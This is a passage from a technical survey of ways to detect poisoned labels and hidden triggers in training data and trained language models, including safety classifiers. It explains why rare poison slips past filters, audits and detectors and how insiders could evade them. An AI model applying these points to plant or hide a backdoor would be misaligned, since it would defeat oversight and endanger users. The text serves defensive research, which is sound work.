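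| Word-frequency comparison | Rare words and phrases, whatever the label | Topics, styles and ordinary words |
| LLM review | Text that matches what the prompt describes | Examples that look ordinary one at a time |
| Rewriting | Exact phrases and harmful answers | False class labels, and triggers based on a topic |

### Estimating accuracy and finding rare attacks

Several audits from 2026 reduce the number of labels people have to read, but their aim is to estimate the overall accuracy of a dataset or model. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sort a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence. People check a random sample from each group, and the estimate weights each group by its size. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, because they only determine the groups. With 200 human checks divided in proportion to group size,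 the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy on a set of difficult questions was typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Dividing the checks equally among the groups raised the typical error to 4.6 points.

They also tested whether an LLM judge could replace most of the human checks. If the judge accepts a fraction A of all answers, r of the right ones and w of the wrong ones, then

accuracy = (A − w) / (r − w).

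If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% of all answers, then 80% of the answers are right. But people still have to check enough answers to measure the first two rates. Even with unlimited free judging, this method needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a judge. In a second test, on questions with images, it didn't need fewer for any pairing.

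In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) choose which labels to check based on the effect of each possible error. Their main example is a scheme that pays landowners for wildlife on their land, where mistaking cattle for a lion changes the payment much more than confusing two common species. Their method, ATLAS, predicts the errors in each group of records and sends more reviews to groups whose errors add the most uncertainty to the final score. On 33,403 wildlife labels, ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also lets auditors stop at any time.

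That dataset is almost the same size as the running example. Two percentage points of 33,403 labels is about 670 labels, or 21 times the number in the attack. The method could also direct reviewers away from poison, because its goal is to estimate the error rate. For that goal, the number of reviews per label in a group is roughly proportional to √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's predicted error rate. A group with 0.1% errors would receive about a seventh as many reviews per label as a group with 5%. Plainly dangerous requests might be a group with few errors, and an attacker could well choose them.

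Reading the least confident labels first has a similar problem. A backdoored annotator may assign high confidence to its false labels, and if someone edits a label afterwards, the recorded confidence is still the one for the original answer.

A team looking for an attack can still choose which labels to read by considering which errors would help an attacker. Someone who wants to get dangerous requests past a safety classifier needs harmful queries labelled "harmless", not the reverse. If half of the ordinary disputes in the running example are of this kind, the team has only about 850 flagged labels to choose from, including all 29 poisoned ones. Reading 85 of them would give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned label as reading 168 from the full flagged set.

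### Planting known errors

The 90% in the worked example is an assumption, but a team can measure the real figure with planted false labels, as it can for human reviewers. If the second model disputes all k of them, the team can be 95% confident that it misses no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

of such errors, which is about 3% for 100 labels. The team can also follow the planted labels through human review to measure the sensitivity of the whole process.

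The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Flipping the labels of 100 ordinary harmful queries doesn't test whether a persuasive phrase would mislead the second model. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe tests that use generated variants of known items, but their guarantee covers only variants generated by the stated method. A team should therefore plant several kinds of error, including some that share a phrase, a topic or a style, and report the sensitivity for each kind.

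The second model may accept or dispute all the labels in a planted attack together, so they are not independent tests. Twenty planted attacks of 32 labels each contain 640 labels but may provide little more information than 20 separate trials. If the process detects 18 of the 20 attacks, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. The team should test each attack in its own copy of the data so that one attack doesn't reveal another.

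Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes a more demanding test. A blue team sets up its filters and audits and leaves them unchanged, while a red team tries to design poison that gets through. If the red team evades the filter after repeated attempts, the AI company could restrict who knows how the filter works. An insider who has seen the planted examples could avoid copying them, so the team should keep those secret too.

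### Phantom Transfer and its limits

Data filters failed most extensively in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, in which a model learned to favour a person, a country or a religion from answers that didn't mention it. Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch known attacks. On a standard backdoor dataset with an invented trigger word, word-frequency comparison and LLM review each found all the poisoned examples. Word-frequency comparison flagged none of the clean examples, and the LLM flagged 6% of them. In another dataset, about food, word-frequency comparison missed all the poisoned examples, but an LLM told about the attack found them all.

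On the Phantom Transfer data, neither method caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers, even when the LLM was told the target and how the attack worked. The same filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples in other tests, so they had little or no ability to distinguish these poisoned answers from clean ones.

The team then applied 11 data-level defences and trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the resulting data. One of the 11 was a control that removed a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often the trained model named the target when asked for its favourite in 50 differently worded questions. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

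| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference data | 84% | 72% | 36% | 59% |
| Word frequency, clean version of the same data | 84% | 68% | 34% | 57% |
| LLM review, attack unknown | 62% | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| LLM review, attack fully described | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
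| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Isolation forest | 68% | 50% | 32% | 76% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

With only 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so many of the differences may be due to chance. Paraphrasing had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they describe even the best results as marginal reductions. It lowered the average from about 60% under random removal to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 57% to 39% for the larger GPT-4.1. But it did not stop the attack, and the smaller model's score for the United Kingdom rose.

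The classifier had an unrealistic advantage because it had trained on real poison for all four targets. Even so, it identified the right category only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five categories, and it stopped one attack out of four.

These datasets were an unusually hard test for activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest because every answer was poisoned. The methods look for groups or outliers, in this case after a public language model has turned each example into a list of numbers, and there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. A filter that removed 6% of the data would leave the other 94% poisoned. In a version with a trigger, half the data was clean, and the attack still survived both paraphrasing and review by an LLM that had been told about the attack.

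These results are weak evidence about a few wrong labels. The attack altered the wording of thousands of answers, but most were good answers, such as "Madrid" for the capital of Spain, so a second model would have no reason to dispute them. The running example has only 32 poisoned items, but each has a label that is wrong under the codebook, so a second model or a human reviewer has an error to find. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in their own poisoned answers, but they did not formally test whether other people would.

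## Finding poisoned examples by their effect on a model

A poisoned label does harm by changing the model trained on it, so a team can train a trial model on the suspect data and look for examples that affect it differently from others with the same label. This doesn't require a second annotator or any knowledge of the trigger. But it works only if the trial model learns the backdoor and the poisoned examples affect it in ways that clean ones don't. Most tests of these methods use images, with far more than one in a thousand examples poisoned.

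### Activation clustering

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it gives an answer. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a backdoored model can reach the same answer for two different reasons. It labels an ordinary query "harmless" because of the content and a poisoned one because of the trigger, so the two should have different representations. The method has five steps:

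1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label.
4. Compress each representation to a few numbers.
5. Split the examples with each label into two groups using k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two group averages.

K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the team still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests. The slowest is to train a new model without the suspect group and see whether that model gives those examples their existing labels. A quicker test compares the groups' sizes, since clean data tended to split about evenly. The third measures how well two groups fit the data compared with one.

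In their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put poisoned examples in a different group from clean ones more than 99% of the time. It is much less likely to separate them when poison is rare. Suppose that half of the labels in the running example are "harmless", so the 32 poisoned examples are among 16,500 with the same label. K-means tries to minimize the variance within the groups. Separating a fraction ε of the examples, at a distance D from the rest, reduces the variance by ε(1 − ε)D². Cutting a bell-shaped group in half reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the standard deviation. For 32 examples among 16,500, separating the poison reduces the variance more only if D is more than about 18σ. Otherwise k-means will probably cut the clean examples in half and leave the poison mixed in with them.

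### Spectral signatures

The method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* looks for a direction instead of two groups. For each label, the team averages the representations and subtracts that average, R̄, from each one. It then finds v, the direction in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that lists them. The score of an example x with representation R(x) is

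τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

The team removes the highest-scoring examples from each label. The number removed per label is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the team expects. The team then trains a new model on the rest.

This works if poison is the main reason that the representations vary. Let ε now be the fraction of examples with one label that are poisoned, and D the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations. The difference between the averages adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line that joins them. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the groups when

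D² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

Here "separate" means that some threshold has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones below it. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary". A constant of about 5 would be enough for their proof when ε is small, so 6 is safe.

In the running example, D must be at least σ√(6 × 16,500/32), or about 56σ. For the smallest attack that Tran and colleagues tested, with 250 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones, the minimum is 11σ. If 90% of the labels in the running example were "harmless", the minimum would be 75σ, because the same 32 examples would be mixed with more clean ones.

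The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at much smaller distances. The proof allows for the least favourable distribution with a given variance, and real representations may be easier to separate. The variance formula implies that v must start to turn towards the poison once ε(1 − ε)D² exceeds σ², which happens when D is about 23σ. If v pointed straight at the poison, a separation of only about 3.5 standard deviations would be enough to pick out most of the 32 examples, according to the boundary for rare signals given earlier. With so few poisoned examples, the main difficulty is therefore finding the right direction.

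These figures also ignore sampling noise. For a finite dataset, the proof uses 10 instead of 6, which raises the distance to 72σ. It also requires on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the length of the representation and n is the number of examples with the label. With d = 4,096, a typical length for a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 20 million examples. The guarantee doesn't cover a dataset of 33,000, though the method might still work on one.

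Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, poisoning about 5% or 10% of one class, which is 0.5% or 1% of the whole dataset. It usually removed all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a clean model. Removing 375 images from each of the ten classes discarded at least 7% of the clean data. The method failed on the raw images, so it depends on the model learning to detect the trigger.

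The defence's success also depends on the type of attack, and a high fraction of poisoned examples doesn't help if the model represents them much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones made to be close to clean images in the model's representation. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned.

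### More directions for rarer poison

When poison is rare, its direction may be among the ten or twenty in which the data varies most without being the first. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested this on models that summarise code. They used three types of trigger, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples, and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 15%. At 1% poison, the average attack success rate after filtering was 97.8% when the score used up to three directions and 10.8% when it used ten or more. At 5% and 10% poison, the average stayed above 75% however many directions the score used.

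The filter also had to remove nearly all the poison. In a further test at 1% poison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of the data left after filtering was poisoned. One attack still succeeded every time, even with the improved settings. The reported success rates in this test are all multiples of 12.5%, so they probably come from very few test examples. But the result agrees with the earlier evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed.

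SPECTRE handles the problem of direction differently. According to *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it uses robust covariance estimation to amplify the spectral signature. It estimates how the clean data varies while limiting the influence of outliers, then rescales the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean and poisoned averages are 5σ apart, along a direction in which the clean data has a standard deviation of only σ/10. Before rescaling, 32 poisoned examples add too little variance to notice. Afterwards, the averages are 50 standard deviations apart, well above the 23 at which v starts to turn towards the poison.

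SPECTRE then gives each example a quantum entropy score, which *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) defines as

τ(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀU(x − x̄),

where x is now the rescaled representation and x̄ is the average. The matrix U gives more weight to directions in which the data varies unusually widely. The score is a compromise between measuring distance along one direction, as spectral signatures do, and measuring it equally along all of them.

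The results vary widely. When Jha and colleagues tested defences against their attack on image labels, SPECTRE removed every false label, while k-means and a simpler spectral method mostly failed. On poisoned synthetic images, SPECTRE worked for one collection, but its accuracy never exceeded 50% for another. These methods also failed on the Phantom Transfer data, though that data had no clean majority for the poison to stand out from.

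### Loss and the course of training

Another sign of poison is how easily the model learns an example. The loss on a label is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A wrong label usually has a high loss at first. Once the model has learned the trigger, poisoned labels have a low loss, perhaps lower than that of many clean labels, because a fixed phrase is easy to learn.

A detector can therefore look for a high loss before the model has learned the backdoor or an unusually low loss afterwards, but nobody knows when the model learns it. The 1,650 ordinary errors in the running example also have high losses, and thousands of plainly harmless queries, such as requests for recipes, also have low ones. A steep fall in loss might be more distinctive, but detecting it requires training on the data several times and recording each example's loss each time.

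Inverse self-paced learning is a more elaborate version. It repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues compared it with other defences in eight tests on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. In the first test, a model trained without a defence correctly classified 19.9% of images with the trigger.

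| Defence, with 1.5% of the images poisoned | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Activation clustering | 19.7% |
| SPECTRE | 20.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2% |
| Strongest-feature method of Khaddaj and colleagues | 85.1% |

Inverse self-paced learning reached at least 82% in seven of the eight tests and 71% in the other. The three methods based on representations did better against some attacks that left the labels correct, but activation clustering and SPECTRE did almost nothing against false labels.

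### Influence functions

Data attribution tries to measure how much each training example contributes to a model's behaviour. The direct way is to remove an example, train again and compare the results, which is impractical for 33,000 examples. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. If training gives slightly more weight to an example x, the loss on another input z changes at a rate of

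−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, which shows how the loss on x responds to small changes in the model's weights, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model. A negative value means that x helps the model give z its label.

Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because backdoors cause no errors on typical test inputs. The defender needs an input z that contains the trigger. Influence functions could therefore help after a dangerous query gets past the classifier. The team could rank the training examples by how strongly they pushed the model towards "harmless" on that query, and read the first few hundred.

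### Looking for the strongest feature

The poisoned examples in the training set all contain the trigger, so training on each one should make the model more confident about the false labels of the others. Khaddaj and colleagues use this effect to look for a backdoor without a test input that contains the trigger. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

The strength of a feature was estimated using 100,000 small image models, each trained on a random part of the data, usually half. A formula called a datamodel was then fitted for every example z. It predicts a model's output on z by adding up a weight for each example included in the model's training data. The weight w(z, x) estimates how much including x changes the output on z.

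For a group G of examples, the strength is approximately the average, over every z in G, of

(average w(z, x) for x in G) − (average w(z, x) for x outside G).

A group of poisoned examples should have a high value because its members support each other. Checking every group is impossible, so a program starts with a random one and swaps members in and out as long as the value rises. It repeats this from 1,000 starting points for each group size it tries. An example's final score depends on how often it appears in the winning groups.

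In the eight tests, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one in 74% to 96% of comparisons. Removing the images with the top tenth of scores, or the top fifth in one test, restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points.

One of the tests at 5% poison failed at first. The models trained on half of the data, which still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. The estimated strength of the backdoor was therefore almost zero. The method worked when the models trained on 30% of the data instead.

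### What would happen at one in a thousand

This problem might not arise in the running example. A random half of the data would contain about 16 poisoned examples, which is probably few enough for each additional one to matter. Each would also contribute more to the backdoor than each of the 750 poisoned images did in the smallest CIFAR-10 tests.

But the poisoned examples would be much harder to find among the weights. With 1.5% poison, about one weight in 4,400 links two poisoned examples, compared with one in a million for 32 poisoned examples among 33,000. Nobody has tested whether the larger individual effects would make up for this.

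If the scores followed the bell curves used earlier, a detector that ranked a poisoned example above a clean one in 96% of comparisons would place about 28 of the 32 poisoned examples in the top tenth. At 74%, it would place about 12 there. The top tenth contains 3,300 labels, about twice as many as the second annotator flagged in the earlier example.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. If fine-tuning a language model on half of the data took one hour on one graphics processor, 100,000 runs would take that processor over eleven years. Fewer runs would give noisier weights.

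### Detectors for language models

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid training altogether by measuring the effect that each example would have on a language model. They calculate the gradient for the model's output layer and find its 16 largest singular values, which show how strongly the example would change the weights in different directions. After dividing these values by their sum to get p₁ to p₁₆, they calculate

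entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The entropy is 0 if the whole change is in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over 16 directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that a poisoned example spreads the change more widely because the model must answer the question and also learn the response to the trigger. They flag examples whose entropy is above a threshold.

GradSentry was tested against four attacks on Llama 2 7B, using four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. It found every poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell to zero. On one dataset, WebQA, 42% to 47% of the examples it flagged were clean, a false positive rate of 8% to 10%. GraCeFul, a rival method that groups examples by their gradients, flagged almost no clean examples on WebQA. It missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones, but the attack still failed. GradSentry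 took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or at most half an hour for 33,000 examples.

Zhao and colleagues report that the method works when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned. It scores each example separately, so in principle its detection rate doesn't depend on the fraction poisoned. But with 32 poisoned examples among 33,000 and the same false positive rate, about 99% of the flagged examples would be clean.

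The method also probably would not work on class labels. Every poisoned answer in these tests ended with the same added phrase and a malicious link. An answer with more tokens (words or parts of words) can change the output layer in more directions, so the entropy may partly measure answer length. If the answer is a single token, such as a one-word label, and the loss counts only the answer, the gradient has one non-zero singular value, so the entropy is zero for both poisoned and clean examples.

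In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) list, for each label, about 100 words that are much more common with that label than with any other. They then insert each word into examples with a different label and check whether a trained model changes its answer. A word that changes most of the answers is probably a trigger.

The models were small versions of Flan-T5, trained to judge whether reviews were positive. When 5% of the positive reviews contained a trigger word and kept their correct labels, that word came first on the list of candidates and changed the model's answer for 91% of negative reviews. The word also had an unusually high word-count score when only 1% of the positive reviews contained it, which is about 0.5% of all the reviews if the two classes were equally large. With false labels, 20 poisoned reviews, or 0.2%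 of the negative ones, produced a backdoor that worked every time, but the defence then needed a longer list of candidates. Testing single words can also miss a trigger phrase. One three-word trigger worked on 99% of reviews, but its most distinctive word alone worked on only 21%.

### Certified detection and unequal classes

Many real datasets are unbalanced. Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, for example, so an attacker who relabels a few harmful ones as harmless hides them in the larger class. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this imbalance helps the attacker and weakens existing defences. On handwritten digits, activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned examples when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and 0.1% when it was 200 times.

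Their own method, randomized probability perturbation, scores each image separately. The team first trains a model briefly on the suspect data. It then adds random noise to an image many times and calculates the average, over all the noisy copies, of

the largest change in the probability of any class.

A trigger usually still works when the image is noisy, so poisoned images should have low scores. To set the threshold, the team scores a separate set of clean images. If it accepts a false positive rate of 5%, it flags images that score below the 5th percentile of the clean scores.

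The method is certified in the sense that Lin and colleagues prove it will detect a poisoned image when the image and the model meet a certain condition. They also prove a probabilistic limit on false positives. The method may miss an attack when the condition isn't met, and the brief training must be long enough for the model to learn the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues tested the method only on images. Small random numbers can be added to pixels but not to words, so a text version would have to alter the words or the numbers that represent them inside the model. In the running example, a 5% false positive rate would also leave people about 1,650 clean labels to read. Relabelling with a second model would leave a similar number, but this method could find poison whose false labels the second model accepts.

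### Cleaning preference data

For preference labels, *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. People can interpret many of these features. The team first trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

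The team looked for features that differed most between chosen and rejected answers, and had GPT-4o rate how relevant they were to safety. This left 32 features, some linked to safe behaviour and others to unsafe behaviour. For each answer, the team added up the safe features, subtracted the unsafe ones and divided by the answer's length. A pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's, so a low score suggests that the annotator preferred the less safe answer.

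Retraining without the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. The improvement over random removal is modest, and removing more pairs didn't increase it.

This experiment removed ordinary bad labels and didn't test for planted ones, so it gives no detection rate or false positive rate for poison. If an attacker swapped the answers in a pair so that a clearly dangerous one was preferred, the pair should get a low score. But a reward model trained on the poisoned data might represent answers containing the trigger differently. The method would also miss a planted preference unrelated to safety.

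### The lowest poison fractions tested

The next table compares the main tests by poison fraction. Where a study removed a fixed share of the data, the figure for clean examples is the lowest possible for that share.

| Test | Lowest poison fraction | Poison found | Clean examples flagged or removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, activation clustering on digits | 0.3–0.4% in the attack demonstrations | 61.8%, falling to 0.1% with imbalance | 10.4%, falling to 0.1% | One training run |
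| Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures on images | 0.5% (5% of one class) | 77–100% | At least 7% | Two training runs |
| Raghuram and colleagues, word test on reviews | About 0.5% (1% of the positive reviews), with correct labels | Trigger word had an unusually high score | No false alarm for the other label at 5% of the positive reviews | About 100 words to test per label |
| Le and colleagues, spectral signatures on code | 1% | Attack success fell to 10.8% on average with ten or more directions | At least 9% | 1,260 processor-hours for 252 settings |
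| Zhao and colleagues, gradients on questions and answers | 1% (detailed results at 10%) | 100% at 10% | 8–10% on WebQA | 20–50 milliseconds per example |
| Khaddaj and colleagues, strongest feature on images | 1.5% | Scored above clean examples in 74–94% of comparisons | At least 8% | 100,000 training runs |
| Shi and colleagues, preference pairs | No planted poison | Not measured | Not measured | One reward model and one autoencoder |

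None of these results is for a poison fraction as low as the running example's one in a thousand. The lowest fraction in the table for a detector on text or code is about 0.5%, roughly five times as high. The certified method has no results on text, and none of these studies measures how well a detector finds planted poison in preference labels.

A team could improve its chances by narrowing the search first. In the earlier relabelling example, a second model disputed about 850 "harmless" labels, 29 of them poisoned. If the team trained a model on all the data but calculated spectral signatures only for the disputed labels, ε would rise from 0.2% to 3.4%, and the distance in the sufficient condition would fall from 56σ to about 13σ. The ordinary errors among the disputed labels would still vary, but unlike the poisoned examples, they wouldn't share a trigger. This approach combines existing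 methods, and a team could test it by planting a few dozen false labels in a copy of its own data.

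## Testing the trained model for a hidden trigger

A team can also test a finished model for a backdoor, even without the training data. This is most useful for a model from outside, such as a downloaded LLM annotator. Testing is difficult because the team doesn't know the trigger.

### Three measures of a backdoor

Souly and colleagues use two other measures of a backdoor besides the attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs containing a phrase that resembles the trigger.

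An ordinary evaluation measures only clean accuracy. When Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, its clean accuracy stayed high and its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The attack success rate would expose the backdoor, but testers can't measure it without the trigger, which they have almost no chance of guessing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers.

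Testers are more likely to guess a phrase close to the trigger than the trigger itself. In the Llama experiments, accuracy also stayed high on near-trigger phrases, so trying them wouldn't have exposed the backdoor, but other backdoors are less precise. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The differences had no clear relation to model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute trigger words produced harmful answers. If one token is enough, a tester needs at most 50,000 guesses.

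### Side effects in a safety classifier

A backdoor might also make a model easier to fool in general. Bowers and colleagues tested this by wrapping harmful queries in text that, like their trigger, gave the classifier a reason to let a message through. The backdoored classifiers let through more of these queries than clean classifiers did. The two did not clearly differ on harmful queries without such text.

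With realistic training sets, this signal was small and unreliable, and many backdoored classifiers were about as hard to fool as clean ones. On Anthropic's internal classifier data, neither of the two poisoned models did much worse against easy or hard attacks. Bowers and colleagues conclude that an insider could probably poison a classifier without testers noticing a loss of resistance to attacks.

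They add that they used fixed test sets, which are weaker than live testers. A person who finds that one wording works slightly better can try variations on it, and might notice a weakness that a fixed set misses. They also suggest having an LLM guess trigger phrases and learn from the classifier's probabilities, but leave this to future work. If a guess lowered the probability of "harmful" from 99% to 90%, the label wouldn't change, but the LLM could use the drop to decide which guesses to pursue.

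### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. Their scanner uses this to recover the trigger in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write whatever comes next. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
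3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially.

Apart from some corrections for degenerate answers, the score of a candidate x in step 3 is

L(x) = the average over prompts of γA + δH + ζD,

and a low score is suspicious. A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the answer, and it falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts.

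The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The team had trained 39 of the 41 models itself, using the same trigger and response in each, so these are not 41 independent tests. Published detection rates may not hold for new models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on their own models, both did worse than their original papers reported.

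The scanner is less suitable when the trigger is a topic, because no fixed string recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an expression of obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one sampling setting. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only over the internet, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

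A safety classifier would also need different test prompts. If the backdoor turns "harmful" into "harmless", it has no visible effect on a question the classifier already labels harmless, so testers must add the candidate triggers to harmful queries. The first step may also reveal little, because a model trained only to predict labels is less likely to memorise the queries.

A team that has the training data can skip the first two steps and take its candidate phrases from the queries labelled "harmless". Testing 100,000 phrases on ten harmful queries each would take a million classifications, which is feasible for a small model. Extracting memorised text is more useful for an annotator whose training data the team has never seen.

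### Trying thousands of tokens

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with a matching clean model trained for each setup. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and some are safety classifiers. In most cases, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. The benchmark assumes that the defender has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

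The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the result shows that the ranking can pick out a trigger that is already on the list. A team can ensure that a single-token trigger is on the list by trying the whole vocabulary, but it can't try every phrase.

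Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a string step by step never recovered the trigger. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, but clean models have such natural triggers too.

A classifier's ordinary weaknesses can also hide the trigger in the ranking. For a safety classifier based on OLMo 3 7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd. For one based on Qwen3 4B, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place was uninformative. But a tester could reject that classifier without knowing the exact trigger, because almost any random token can fool it.

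To separate planted triggers from ordinary weaknesses, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing. If σ₁ is the largest such effect, each candidate c gets the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, as if they bypassed the part of the model that produces refusals. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. This evidence is thin because the planted triggers appear only as one average per model size, and the paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, not 0.80.

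When a backdoor's trigger is based on meaning, related phrases also set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor triggered by various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests. A tester could therefore find such a backdoor by trying a list of broad topics, without knowing its exact subject.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

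The change in a model's weights during fine-tuning can reveal a trigger without anyone running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a three-step method based on the idea that fine-tuning a model to react to one token must change the weights that process that token.

The auditor first subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix in the early layers. Next, for every token k in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates

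s(k) = the average length of ΔW·x(k),

where x(k) is what the layer receives when the input ends with that token, measured on the original base model. A large value means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to the token a great deal. But some tokens have large values after any fine-tuning, and the scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The last step therefore compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

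z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k.

The token with the highest z in any of the layers is the answer.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, this token was part of the real trigger phrase. The 14 runs used six phrases, and the trigger appeared in about one in eight training examples. In another test, the original version of the method flagged two of six clean models, while an adjusted version flagged none. The largest model in the main test had fewer than 400 million parameters, and weight analysis has tended to work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a different method that ranked a backdoored model above a clean one in every comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, but in only 65% of comparisons at 7 billion.

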